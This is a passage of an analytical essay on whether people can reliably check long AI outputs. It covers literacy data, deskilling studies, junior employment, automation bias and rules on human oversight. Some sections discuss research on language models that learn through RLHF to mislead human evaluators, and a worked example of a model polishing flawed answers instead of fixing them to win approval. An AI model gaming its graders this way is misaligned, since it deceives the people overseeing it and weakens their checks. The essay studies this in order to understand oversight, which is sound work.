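The result is a poor basis for predictions about checkers. *Bleak House* dates from the 1850s and opens with fog, mud and the workings of an English court that few Americans have heard of. The students' average reading score on the ACT, a US university entrance test, was 22.4, which the researchers classed as low-intermediate, so they were not the country's strongest readers. The study also can't show a decline, because the researchers ran it in 2015 and had no earlier group for comparison.

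All the students who got lost were confident that they could read the rest of the 900-page novel by skimming it and relying on online study notes. A checker with the same habits might approve a long report without realising how little of it they had understood.

Other studies of students have less dramatic results. *Empirical insights into college students’ academic reading comprehension in the United States* tested 910 first-year students at three institutions in the north-east. The students did best on background knowledge and general comprehension, and struggled with figurative language and jargon. Jargon is a particular problem for anyone who checks work outside their own field. Wexler cites evidence that comprehension starts to suffer when 2% of the words are unfamiliar, or 1,000 words in a 50,000-word report.

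In 2016, over a third of students in a first-year writing course at the University of North Alabama scored below college level on a standard reading test, Davis reported in the student newspaper (*Study shows students have a hard time reading*). None of these studies followed students into a profession or asked them to find errors, and most of the students were near the start of their degrees. The results still fit PIAAC's finding that 40% of graduates read below Level 3.

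### Low literacy at work

Axios' *AI is masking America's "post-literate" workforce* (June 2026) cites an estimate that about 130 million US adults read below the level of an 11- or 12-year-old. Experts warned in the story that AI can hide weak reading until a worker has to make a judgement or evaluate an AI-generated answer. Stephen Reder, a linguist at Portland State University, expected AI to increase the need for workers with good basic skills.

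This argument is weak when applied to specialist checkers. Few of the people in that estimate are people a developer would hire to grade legal analysis or a hospital would ask to review scans. The number of very weak readers can grow without reducing the number of strong ones, and in the United States scores near the top have held steady. Axios also gave no measurements of how often workers with low literacy miss errors in AI answers.

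The argument is much stronger for non-specialists, because the only person who checks most AI answers is the one who asked. According to NCES, 28% of US adults score at Level 1 or below in literacy. Someone at Level 1 can find a clearly marked fact on a page, but would probably miss a warning on page three that contradicts the instructions on page one.

Reading levels matter most when many people rely on one person to check a text. Amanda Bergson-Shilcock of the National Skills Coalition told Axios that low literacy among supervisors can affect performance and compliance across a workplace. A supervisor who reads poorly could approve AI-written safety instructions for a crew without noticing a missing step.

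## Does relying on AI stop people from becoming able checkers?

In short experiments, people usually learn less from a task when AI does most of the work. How much less depends on what they ask the AI to do, and some uses seem to do no harm. The evidence is weaker that experienced people lose skills they already have, or that AI is eliminating the junior jobs in which people become experts. Researchers call it deskilling when people lose an ability, or never acquire it, because a machine does the work that used to exercise it.

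Deskilling could reduce the number of able checkers even if nobody's reading score changed. A hydrologist who realises that a sea wall would push water towards the next town probably learned to think of such effects by working on rivers and writing reports about them.

### Writing as practice for checking

Someone who writes a long report has to decide what each chapter must establish, keep the figures consistent and find sources for the main claims. A checker looks for failures in each of these. Neither PISA nor PIAAC tests writing, so they cannot show whether people have become worse at writing long texts.

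Writing seems to help reading. In *Writing to Read* (2010), Steve Graham and Michael Hebert pooled the results of experiments with school students. When students wrote about a text, for example by summarising it, their scores on standardised comprehension tests rose by about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to above about 66% of it. Writing more in general raised scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, and lessons in how to write raised them by about 0.2.

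Summarising is the kind of writing with the largest benefit, but it is also one of the easiest to skip, because a chatbot can summarise a chapter in seconds. The experiments involved schoolchildren, so it is a guess that a lawyer who stops drafting contracts would become worse at reading them.

### Students who use AI to draft and summarise

Most 15-year-olds now use AI for schoolwork. In PISA 2025, only 14% of students across OECD countries said they never or almost never used a chatbot for any of the four purposes in the questionnaire, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. The most common purpose was "to help me learn", followed by preliminary research, drafting written assignments and summarising assigned texts. About one in five students used AI almost daily.

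Students who used AI to draft assignments every day or almost every day averaged 481 in science, compared with 509 for those who never or almost never did, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). Because the OECD compared science scores, this is only indirect evidence about reading.

In *AI is hurting student test scores* (Fortune, 2026), Hong wrote that AI had led to a decline in skills. The OECD is more cautious, warning that the scores may reflect which students choose to use AI and how they use it. Students who find an assignment hard have more reason to hand it to a chatbot, and that alone could produce a gap in scores between students who use AI and those who don't. Family background is a less likely explanation, because students who avoid AI tend to come from poorer homes, where scores are usually lower.

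Some of the results are hard to explain if AI use itself lowers scores. Students who had AI summarise texts between once a month and twice a week outscored both those who did it daily and those who did it twice a year or less. Such rare use is unlikely to do more harm than weekly use, so the groups must differ in other ways. Students who used AI weekly "to help me learn" did about as well as non-users after the OECD adjusted for family background.

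About six in ten students said they had been asked in lessons to assess AI-generated information, which is a simple form of training for checkers. In its press release, the OECD stressed that frequent AI users who had such lessons tended to do better than those who had not. But according to a note in the full chapter, the OECD found no average link between this practice and science scores after allowing for family background, although it did find one for practice in assessing online information generally.

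Longer-term data give more reason for concern. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI can easily solve, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. The drop in study time is consistent with students having begun to skip practice. As with PISA, nobody randomly assigned students to use or avoid AI.

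### The essay experiment

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the best-known experiment on AI and writing, measured the brain activity of 54 people, mostly university students, as they wrote essays. It used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. A third of the participants used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no tools. Each person stayed in the same group for three sessions. In a fourth session, which 18 people attended, the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT.

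Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them. When ChatGPT users later wrote unaided, they did not fully catch up. The researchers called this effect "cognitive debt".

That conclusion goes well beyond the data. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that such a study would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* used up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG signals without clearly explaining how it guarded against chance findings. It also contradicts itself about the fourth session, reporting in one place that the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately and in another that they quoted them less accurately.

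Even the firmest result has a simple explanation, which is that people remember less of a text they didn't write. Quoting a sentence is also a poor test of whether someone has understood an argument. Stanković and colleagues point out that people who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those who used no tools, which counts against the theory that relying on any tool builds up cognitive debt. Weaker brain connectivity might only mean that the task was easier.

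The memory finding is still relevant to checking because it suggests that people handed in essays they had barely absorbed. Someone who signs off an AI-written report they have barely absorbed will not notice if two chapters contradict each other.

The stage at which people start using AI may matter too. Education Week (2025) reported that people who had first written on a topic unaided showed more brain activity when they later used ChatGPT for it. Kosmyna took this as a hint that timing matters. The evidence is limited because few people took part in the final session and they were writing on topics they already knew.

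### Learning to program with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested more directly whether AI use interferes with the skills a checker needs. They worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had no obvious interest in finding that it does. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, to learn Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that lets a program do several things at once. None had used it before.

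Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood the library's concepts and could read and find errors in code that used it.

The AI users averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The effect was about 0.74 standard deviations, which would put the average AI user below roughly 77% of the people who worked without AI. AI users finished only about two minutes faster (23 minutes versus 25), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

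The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. If so, a beginner who never gets stuck misses the experience that a checker needs most. The gap was smallest on questions about reading code, probably because both groups had read plenty of it.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

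| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

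The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people who had no AI. This suggests that access to AI does little harm to people who keep trying to understand the work. But people chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

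The experiment probably exaggerates the harm in one respect. Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as possible and paid them all the same $150, so they had little reason to learn a library they might never use again. An employee who expects to use a library for years has more reason to learn it. But the experiment may understate the harm in another respect, because participants had to think of questions for a chatbot, whereas newer coding agents edit a program directly and need less from the user.

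In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that wrote the code for them. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only generic snippets of five lines or fewer. The agent users finished faster and with more accurate programs, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code. Because every student had some AI help, the experiment can't show how either group would compare with people working alone.

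Some of those questions tested memory of details a real reviewer could look up, such as which functions the program contained. Agent users also did worse when they had to say what a piece of code was for. They were not clearly worse at predicting what would happen if someone changed the code, which seems closest to a checker's work. When the students then had to add features without the agent, those who had used it earlier did about as well as the others, partly because they were starting from better code.

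Students who knew more about web development understood their code better, whichever tool they used. But among those who used the agent, that knowledge made no difference to the quality of the finished program. So an employer who judges juniors by their finished work would struggle to tell which of them could check it.

AI can also help beginners. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) summarises a randomised trial from 2023, in which an AI code generator helped learners aged 10 to 17 complete more tasks and retain more, without harming their later coding by hand. Beginners often get stuck on details that teach them little, and AI may help by handling those details. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, several people without AI struggled with ordinary punctuation and formatting rules that had nothing to do with Trio. The AI group in that pilot still learned less about Trio,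 so removing these difficulties is not always enough.

Shen and Tamkin's earliest pilots also show that it may be hard to get people to practise without AI. In the first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did despite explicit warnings.

### Do experienced people lose their skills?

The programming experiments involved skills people had yet to learn. The most widely cited evidence on whether AI erodes skills people already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland.

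Researchers followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths on the screen. The doctors still did some examinations without AI, and the researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before it was introduced with those from the three months after. Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so sampling chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

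Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* describes the fall in the detection rate as doctors performing worse when AI suddenly disappears. The study can't establish that, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or patients to have an unaided examination. The detection rate is the share of all patients in whom a doctor found an adenoma. Nobody knows how many patients had adenomas, so the rate can't be treated as a checker's hit rate. If the later patients were healthier, the rate would have fallen even if the doctors were as good as ever. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences and the fall remained, but they could only adjust for what they had measured.

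The doctors may also have lost motivation rather than ability. A doctor used to on-screen alerts might look less carefully when they are switched off, or might assume that difficult cases will get an AI-assisted examination. Three months of results can't show whether the doctors lost motivation or ability, or whether they would have recovered with practice.

The result is worth taking seriously because the doctors were experienced and the outcome matters to patients. It is a reason to run more trials, but it is weak evidence about an engineer who reads reports, because reading a report is very different from spotting shapes on a moving image.

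### Bainbridge's irony

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation might weaken the people who supervise it. In the industrial plants she wrote about, engineers automated the routine work and left an operator to watch the machinery and take over if it failed. Bainbridge called the problem an irony of automation. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more the system can do, the more the operator's skill and awareness fade, which leaves the operator least prepared when most needed.

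Bainbridge argued that people keep a skill by using it, and that automation takes away most of the occasions for doing so. The occasions that remain are the ones the machine couldn't handle, which tend to be the hardest. Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant could rely on what they had learned from running it by hand, but that later generations would not have that experience.

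Most of the experienced professionals who graded OpenAI's GDPval tasks must have learned their jobs before ChatGPT existed. The lawyers among them can recognise a poor brief partly because they have written many themselves, but their successors may write very few if AI does the drafting.

In another way, the comparison with a control room is too pessimistic. An operator may watch steady dials for months, but someone who checks a 50,000-word report properly gets a lot of practice at sustained reading. Reviewing can also teach people about the subject, especially if they later find out which errors they missed. But a full-time reviewer loses practice in planning, calculating and writing. The programming experiments suggest that this loss matters, because people who had to produce code themselves generally understood it better.

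Many people who use AI do not review its work closely. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who assumed that code was correct because it had passed automated tests. A reviewer who relies on tests this way gets little practice at writing or reading code. However, people who don't review AI output thoroughly at work may still be able to do so.

### The missing junior loop

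Bainbridge was concerned with the individual operator. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the worry to the whole economy. In their model, a company considers two costs for each task. In words, the formulas are:

- cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
- cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience

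If computing power doubles, the cost to automate halves but the cost to verify stays the same, so the gap between them widens.

The time until the result is known varies widely. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a badly designed sea wall may stand for twenty years before a storm exposes the mistake. An experienced engineer can foresee the problem before the storm, which is why, in the formula, experience lowers the cost of verification. But experience also raises wages. If an expert with twice the experience earns three times as much, verification costs 50% more.

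Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which gives companies a financial reason to use AI's work unchecked. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray reports Catalini's view that the companies that profit will be those that understand the risks of AI output and can take responsibility for it. If so, demand for good checkers should rise.

The supply may fall at the same time, through what Catalini and colleagues call the "missing junior loop". Juniors learn by doing routine work, and this is the work that companies automate first. The model describes how a society's stock of expertise changes:

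change in expertise = δ × education^γ × practice^(1−γ) − d × expertise

Here δ sets how quickly people learn, and d is the rate at which they lose expertise. γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much learning depends on education rather than practice. Practice includes routine work and simulated work, and unrealistic simulations count for less.

If γ is 0.5, education does not change, and automation cuts practice to a quarter of its former level, new expertise forms at half the old rate, because the square root of a quarter is a half. The stock of expertise changes little at first because the existing experts are still there. It shrinks gradually as their expertise is lost, until it settles at half its original size. If practice fell to zero, no new expertise would form, however much education people received.

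The size of the effect depends heavily on γ. When γ is 0.8, for work that people can learn mainly from books, the same loss of practice would reduce new expertise by only about 24%. The model also leaves out checking as a form of practice. Under its equation, a junior who spends all day going through AI-written reports with a senior engineer learns nothing from it, which is surely wrong. How much people learn from reviewing compared with doing is one of the main things researchers would need to measure before using the model to make predictions.

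Catalini and colleagues also describe how experts' corrections to AI's work become data for training better systems. The researchers call this the "codifier's curse", because the experts are helping to automate their own jobs. If the systems learned enough to need less checking, a smaller supply of experts would matter less. But in their model, the same process lets AI take on more work, some of which people cannot afford to verify.

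### Are junior jobs disappearing?

If the missing junior loop is real, young people should be finding it harder to get the jobs that AI can do best. Catalini and colleagues cite research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others that seems to show this. According to Murray, employment among younger workers in AI-exposed jobs has fallen by about 16%.

The 2025 research used US payroll records. The 16% is the decline in employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, relative to those in less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held up. This matches the model's prediction, since AI would replace routine work first and experience would protect the people who have it.

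An ordinary hiring freeze would also produce this pattern, because a company that stops recruiting will soon have fewer employees in their early twenties, while its older employees stay. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, eight months after the US central bank began to raise interest rates, so timing does little to separate the effects of AI from those of higher rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for changes that affected a whole company, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, but companies may still have cut software projects more than other work.

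Moving work abroad could have a similar effect. Employers could also stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to replace them, in which case AI would have caused the loss of those jobs before it could do the work. The evidence fits the missing junior loop, but it doesn't show how much of the decline AI caused.

If the whole 16% decline is due to AI and lasts, the affected professions would eventually have about a sixth fewer experienced people than otherwise, assuming the same share of recruits stayed and became competent. A fall from 12% to 10% in the share of adults reading at PIAAC's Level 4 or above would reduce the number of checkers by about the same proportion. The loss would be serious, but far smaller than the collapse that would follow if companies stopped hiring juniors altogether, and it would take ten or fifteen years to appear in full.

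What the remaining juniors learn could matter more than how many there are. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior software developers, most of whom felt that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. One expected never to be as good as someone who had grown up without AI. Software engineers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they were less likely to break a large problem into parts or step through a program line by line. Both habits help people find errors. But both studies rely on self-reports, and the engineers may use these habits less because they no longer need them.

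Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Communications of the ACM that AI makes experienced programmers faster but can harm younger ones, who benefit from working with experts. In 12 of the 13 interviews, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to write a particular piece of code, because AI answered such questions. They still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and the software's overall design.

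That may be less of a loss than it sounds. Questions about design and business rules are closer to what a checker has to judge than questions about syntax are, and seniors have more time for them when they don't have to explain syntax. But juniors who have never struggled with the details may not know which questions to ask. Some interviewees had made rules to protect themselves. One, with a year's experience, refused to use any function without understanding the reason for it, and another, only four months into the job, insisted on knowing why something worked.

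## How accurately do people judge long AI outputs?

In the main experiments, people checking AI outputs approved roughly 30% to 75% of the flawed ones, even though most of the texts were far shorter than a report. Short deadlines and a tendency to trust the machine probably explain some of these failures. Weak reading may explain some too, but no published experiment seems to have measured both checkers' reading ability and their success at finding errors in AI work.

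The reason checkers miss errors determines how worrying the decline in reading scores is. If they miss errors mainly because they are rushed, employers can give them more time, and a fall in literacy would have little effect on how many errors they catch.

### Judging against the clock

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment, in which people judged the work of small language models before and after RLHF. In the reading task, each person saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and they earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the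 programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests.

After RLHF, people approved more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more correct. Wen and colleagues ran the reading task with two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and one trained on the general preferences of chatbot users.

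| Task | Outputs misjudged, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column shows what Wen and colleagues call false-positive rates, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved. With the specialised reward model, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators caught therefore fell from 59% before RLHF to about 35% after it. Guessing would have caught about half, so even before RLHF the evaluators did not do much better than chance.

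The evaluators do not seem to have slacked off. They used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. But at an average reading speed, three minutes is enough for only about 700 words, less than a fifth of the passage. The official answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people can answer such questions when they have time to read. The time limit therefore seems the most likely cause of the evaluators' errors, although Wen and colleagues did not try a longer one.

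The finding about RLHF is now in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, reports that the models saw only the start of each passage during training, and that in 86% to 88% of cases this part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage at all. Under those conditions, a model can learn only to sound right. When the critics supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and revised the prompts, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They tried this for only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real graders often can't read everything either.

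The critique concerns RLHF training, so it does not affect the results for models that had not yet been through RLHF. In the reading task, human evaluators approved more than 40% of those models' wrong answers.

### Errors people miss without a deadline

More time would not prevent every error. In *Validation of illustrated texts*, Frick and Schüler (2026) asked 180 adults to read 20 short stories, one sentence at a time and at their own pace, and to say whether each sentence fitted everything before it. In one story, two elderly men see people playing a card game in the park, and later one of them wants to go back to the chess game. Readers caught 57% of such contradictions and wrongly flagged about 4% of the equivalent sentences in stories without a contradiction, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9.

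These were simple stories of under 200 words, written by people, and only about 70 words of unrelated text separated the contradictory statements. Frick and Schüler also excluded anyone who failed their attention checks. When they later asked which game the people in the park had been playing, most readers of the contradictory version remembered the card game, so forgetting probably doesn't explain all the misses.

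This suggests that the official with the imaginary flood report might struggle to notice that it gives two different figures for the cost of the sea wall, a hundred pages apart. But an official has notes, a search function and more reason to care than an online volunteer with 20 stories to get through.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with AI text. The researchers showed 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with an AI-written answer of 42 to 150 words. In seven of the answers, they had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning above it, so a reader could find the error by comparing the last line with the rest. The professionals caught an estimated 25% of the flawed answers in the shortest third, 54% in the middle third and 31% in the longest third. They also rejected between 19% and 29% of the sound answers. Among the shortest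 answers, they could not tell flawed from sound, and were slightly more likely to reject a sound answer than a flawed one.

Friedman and colleagues conclude that medium-length answers may help people think critically. The evidence is weak, because each problem came with only one answer and there were only seven flawed answers across all three lengths. The medium-length ones may have belonged to easier problems.

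The low scores are more informative than the differences between them. Participants earned $70 an hour, the answers took less than a minute to read, and the problems required no specialist knowledge. The remaining explanations are poor reasoning, lack of effort or a readiness to go along with the AI, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

### Longer and more confident answers

Studies from before 2025 found that length and confidence could sway people's judgement. Wen and colleagues cite several in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or wordy. The same bias can affect training. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) reported that reward models' scores rose strongly with length and that training on those scores made outputs longer.

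Recent results are mixed. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that human graders of long factual answers matched the reference judgements less often than an AI grader with fact-checking tools did. It suggests time limits and fatigue as reasons, and cites earlier evidence that an assertive tone makes people misjudge how many factual errors an answer contains. But Friedman and colleagues' participants didn't simply prefer longer answers, since they accepted about 69% of the longest flawed answers and 75% of the shortest. The longest answers in that study were only about a paragraph, though, and people may react differently to ten pages.

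Longer outputs also give a checker more errors to find. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that the number of contradictions in AI-written stories grew in proportion to length. About nine out of ten stories by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of 2025, were longer than 6,000 words. Newer models may make fewer errors per page.

The work of finding contradictions could grow faster than the text, because each contradiction involves two passages. A report with 100 factual claims contains 4,950 pairs of claims that could conflict, and one with 200 claims contains 19,900. Nobody compares them all. Good checkers know which pairs are worth comparing, partly from subject knowledge.

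None of these experiments used a text nearly as long as a 50,000-word report. People are unlikely to judge a report of that length more accurately than a paragraph, but nobody seems to have measured how the hit rate changes with length.

### What mistaken labels teach a model

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and graders have a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. They catch 60 flawed outputs and miss 40. They also wrongly flag 90 of the 900 sound outputs, so most of the 150 outputs they flag are sound.

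The grading is still somewhat useful to someone who only wants to use the outputs. Of the 850 outputs the graders approve, 40 are flawed, which is about 5% instead of the original 10%.

The effect on training depends on which errors the graders miss. If they miss errors at random, a reward model learns to predict 90% approval for sound outputs and 40% for flawed ones. Correcting a flaw then raises the expected approval by 50 percentage points, half as much as with perfect labels. Training would be less efficient but would still push the language model toward sound outputs.

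Now suppose half of the flawed outputs and half of the sound ones have a polished, confident style that sways the graders. The numbers in this table are invented, but they give the same overall hit rate and false-alarm rate as before.

| | Plain style | Polished style |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs approved | 0 of 50 (0%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Sound outputs approved | 360 of 450 (80%) | 450 of 450 (100%) |

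A model that writes a plain, flawed answer can now raise its approval from 0% to 80% either by correcting the answer or by polishing it. If polishing is easier to learn, as it probably is for hard questions, the model will learn to do that first.

A developer who knows only the overall hit rate cannot tell these two cases apart. Collecting more labels would help if the graders' errors are random, but if the graders favor polish, it would only confirm that preference. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve fluent plans without reading them closely, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and the next system produces plans that are even easier to skim. They present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

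### Do experts agree on what is wrong?

Measuring a hit rate requires knowing which outputs are flawed. When a long output has no answer key, developers usually have to rely on expert opinion, and experts often disagree, as OpenAI's GDPval graders did.

*Real-World Summarization* (2025) compared the errors two people marked in the same AI-written summaries. In one set, one person marked 176 errors and the other 154, so they seem to have been about equally strict. But they mostly marked different things. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, their overlap scores ranged from about 0.18 to 0.38, depending on the method of comparison.

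People can disagree even about what a document contains. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how researchers use human judges to evaluate long AI texts. For the review, an undergraduate and two master's students read research papers and answered questions such as whether a paper gave the number of judges. After three weeks of training, the students matched the lead researchers' answers on 81% of the yes-or-no questions. They would have matched on roughly 60% by chance, because most such questions have a more common answer. The reported kappa of 0.51 means the students achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance. The test covered only five papers, but the students were motivated and were looking for plain facts in their own field.

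The review suggests that many published figures on human judgement are hard to interpret, because only around half of the papers included the judges' guidelines or explained why the researchers chose to measure particular qualities. Mei and colleagues' counts also imply that the share of papers on long AI texts that used human judges fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, although the total number of these papers nearly doubled, from 446 to 872.

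Disagreement between two checkers can mean that they have different standards or that each has missed errors the other found. In the second case, adding a checker helps a lot. If two people each catch 60% of errors and miss errors independently, at least one of them will catch 84%. The gain is smaller if they tend to miss the same errors. But if each wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs, together they will flag up to 19%, and the total reading time doubles.

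### Automation bias

Some checkers miss an error because they defer to the machine, accepting its suggestion even though the available evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and researchers first described it in aviation. It differs from poor reading skill because the person may have been able to reach the right answer alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

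| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, but the most experienced group was more than twice as good as the least experienced one at resisting a wrong suggestion. A hospital that tested its radiologists only with correct suggestions would conclude that experience made little difference. Part of the gap between the columns may exist because correct suggestions helped people, rather than because wrong ones misled them. The radiologists were also judging images rather than text, so reading ability had very little to do with the results.

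A more recent trial involved text. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Those whose version of ChatGPT gave suggestions with serious planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those who got error-free suggestions. The newsletter AI-Rx gives the average scores as 73.3% and 84.9% respectively, and says that only three of the six cases contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases would have been about 23 points. The trial shows that AI errors can mislead physicians even after a course, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

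The effect may be milder in everyday documents. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, junior doctors with limited time edited summaries of patients' hospital stays. They made over 20% fewer edits to the AI drafts than to those written by physicians, even though the AI drafts were 25% longer. Senior doctors then rated the edited versions equal in overall quality, but thought the AI ones contained slightly more invented content, by about one point on a ten-point scale. The junior doctors may have trusted the AI drafts too much, or the drafts may have needed less work.

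People do catch some errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one invented item, a record of procedures, including a splint, that nobody had carried out. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the item, and the least experienced left it in. One error is far too few to estimate how often physicians catch such errors.

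Motivation partly explains automation bias. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 319 office workers and other professionals about 936 occasions when they had used AI. The more confidence they had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. Less scrutiny may be sensible when the AI is usually right, since nobody can check everything, but it becomes a problem when people judge the AI's reliability by the wrong signs. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as evidence of accuracy.

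### Can rules requiring human oversight work?

Many laws assume that a person can catch a machine's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems and to stay alert to automation bias. In 2022, the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms, and argued that people are generally unable to do what such policies ask. Worse, he argued, the policies give a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems and avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

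One reply is that imperfect checking is better than none, since the graders in the example with 1,000 outputs caught 60 of the 100 flawed ones. This holds if the agency would have used the system anyway. But if officials adopted it only because a person would be checking, the oversight rule led to 40 uncaught flawed outputs that would not otherwise have existed, which is Green's point.

Another reply is that Green's evidence came from a different kind of system. Many government algorithms produce a score, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, with little for an official to examine. An AI-written report contains arguments and sources that a checker can follow up. Mitchell and colleagues think long, open-ended outputs are harder to oversee because they often have no single correct answer to check against. These views are compatible, since a checker can easily establish whether a cited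 survey covers the right river but will find it harder to judge whether the whole report gives good advice.

Gaube and colleagues are more optimistic than Green about what good design can achieve. They argue that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseers are and whether they can act on what they find, all of which organisations can influence. But they agree with Green that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. Their framework is a proposal rather than evidence that oversight works.

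People might also learn not to trust every AI output, as they did with search results. Mitchell and colleagues reject the comparison because AI agents take actions that a user has to authorise, whereas a search engine only returns pages to read. Their objection is weaker for reports, which are also something to read. However, people learn what to trust from feedback, and someone who approves a flawed report may never find out that it was flawed.

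Green proposed that an agency should have to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the planned oversight works, and then submit its case to public review. That seems reasonable given the results above. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial were qualified, trained and free to ignore the AI, so an agency that looked only at those conditions would have expected them to do better.

### Does reading ability make the difference?

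The third link in the argument for a coming shortage is that weaker readers miss more errors or need more time to find them. This is plausible but appears to be untested in adults who check AI outputs.

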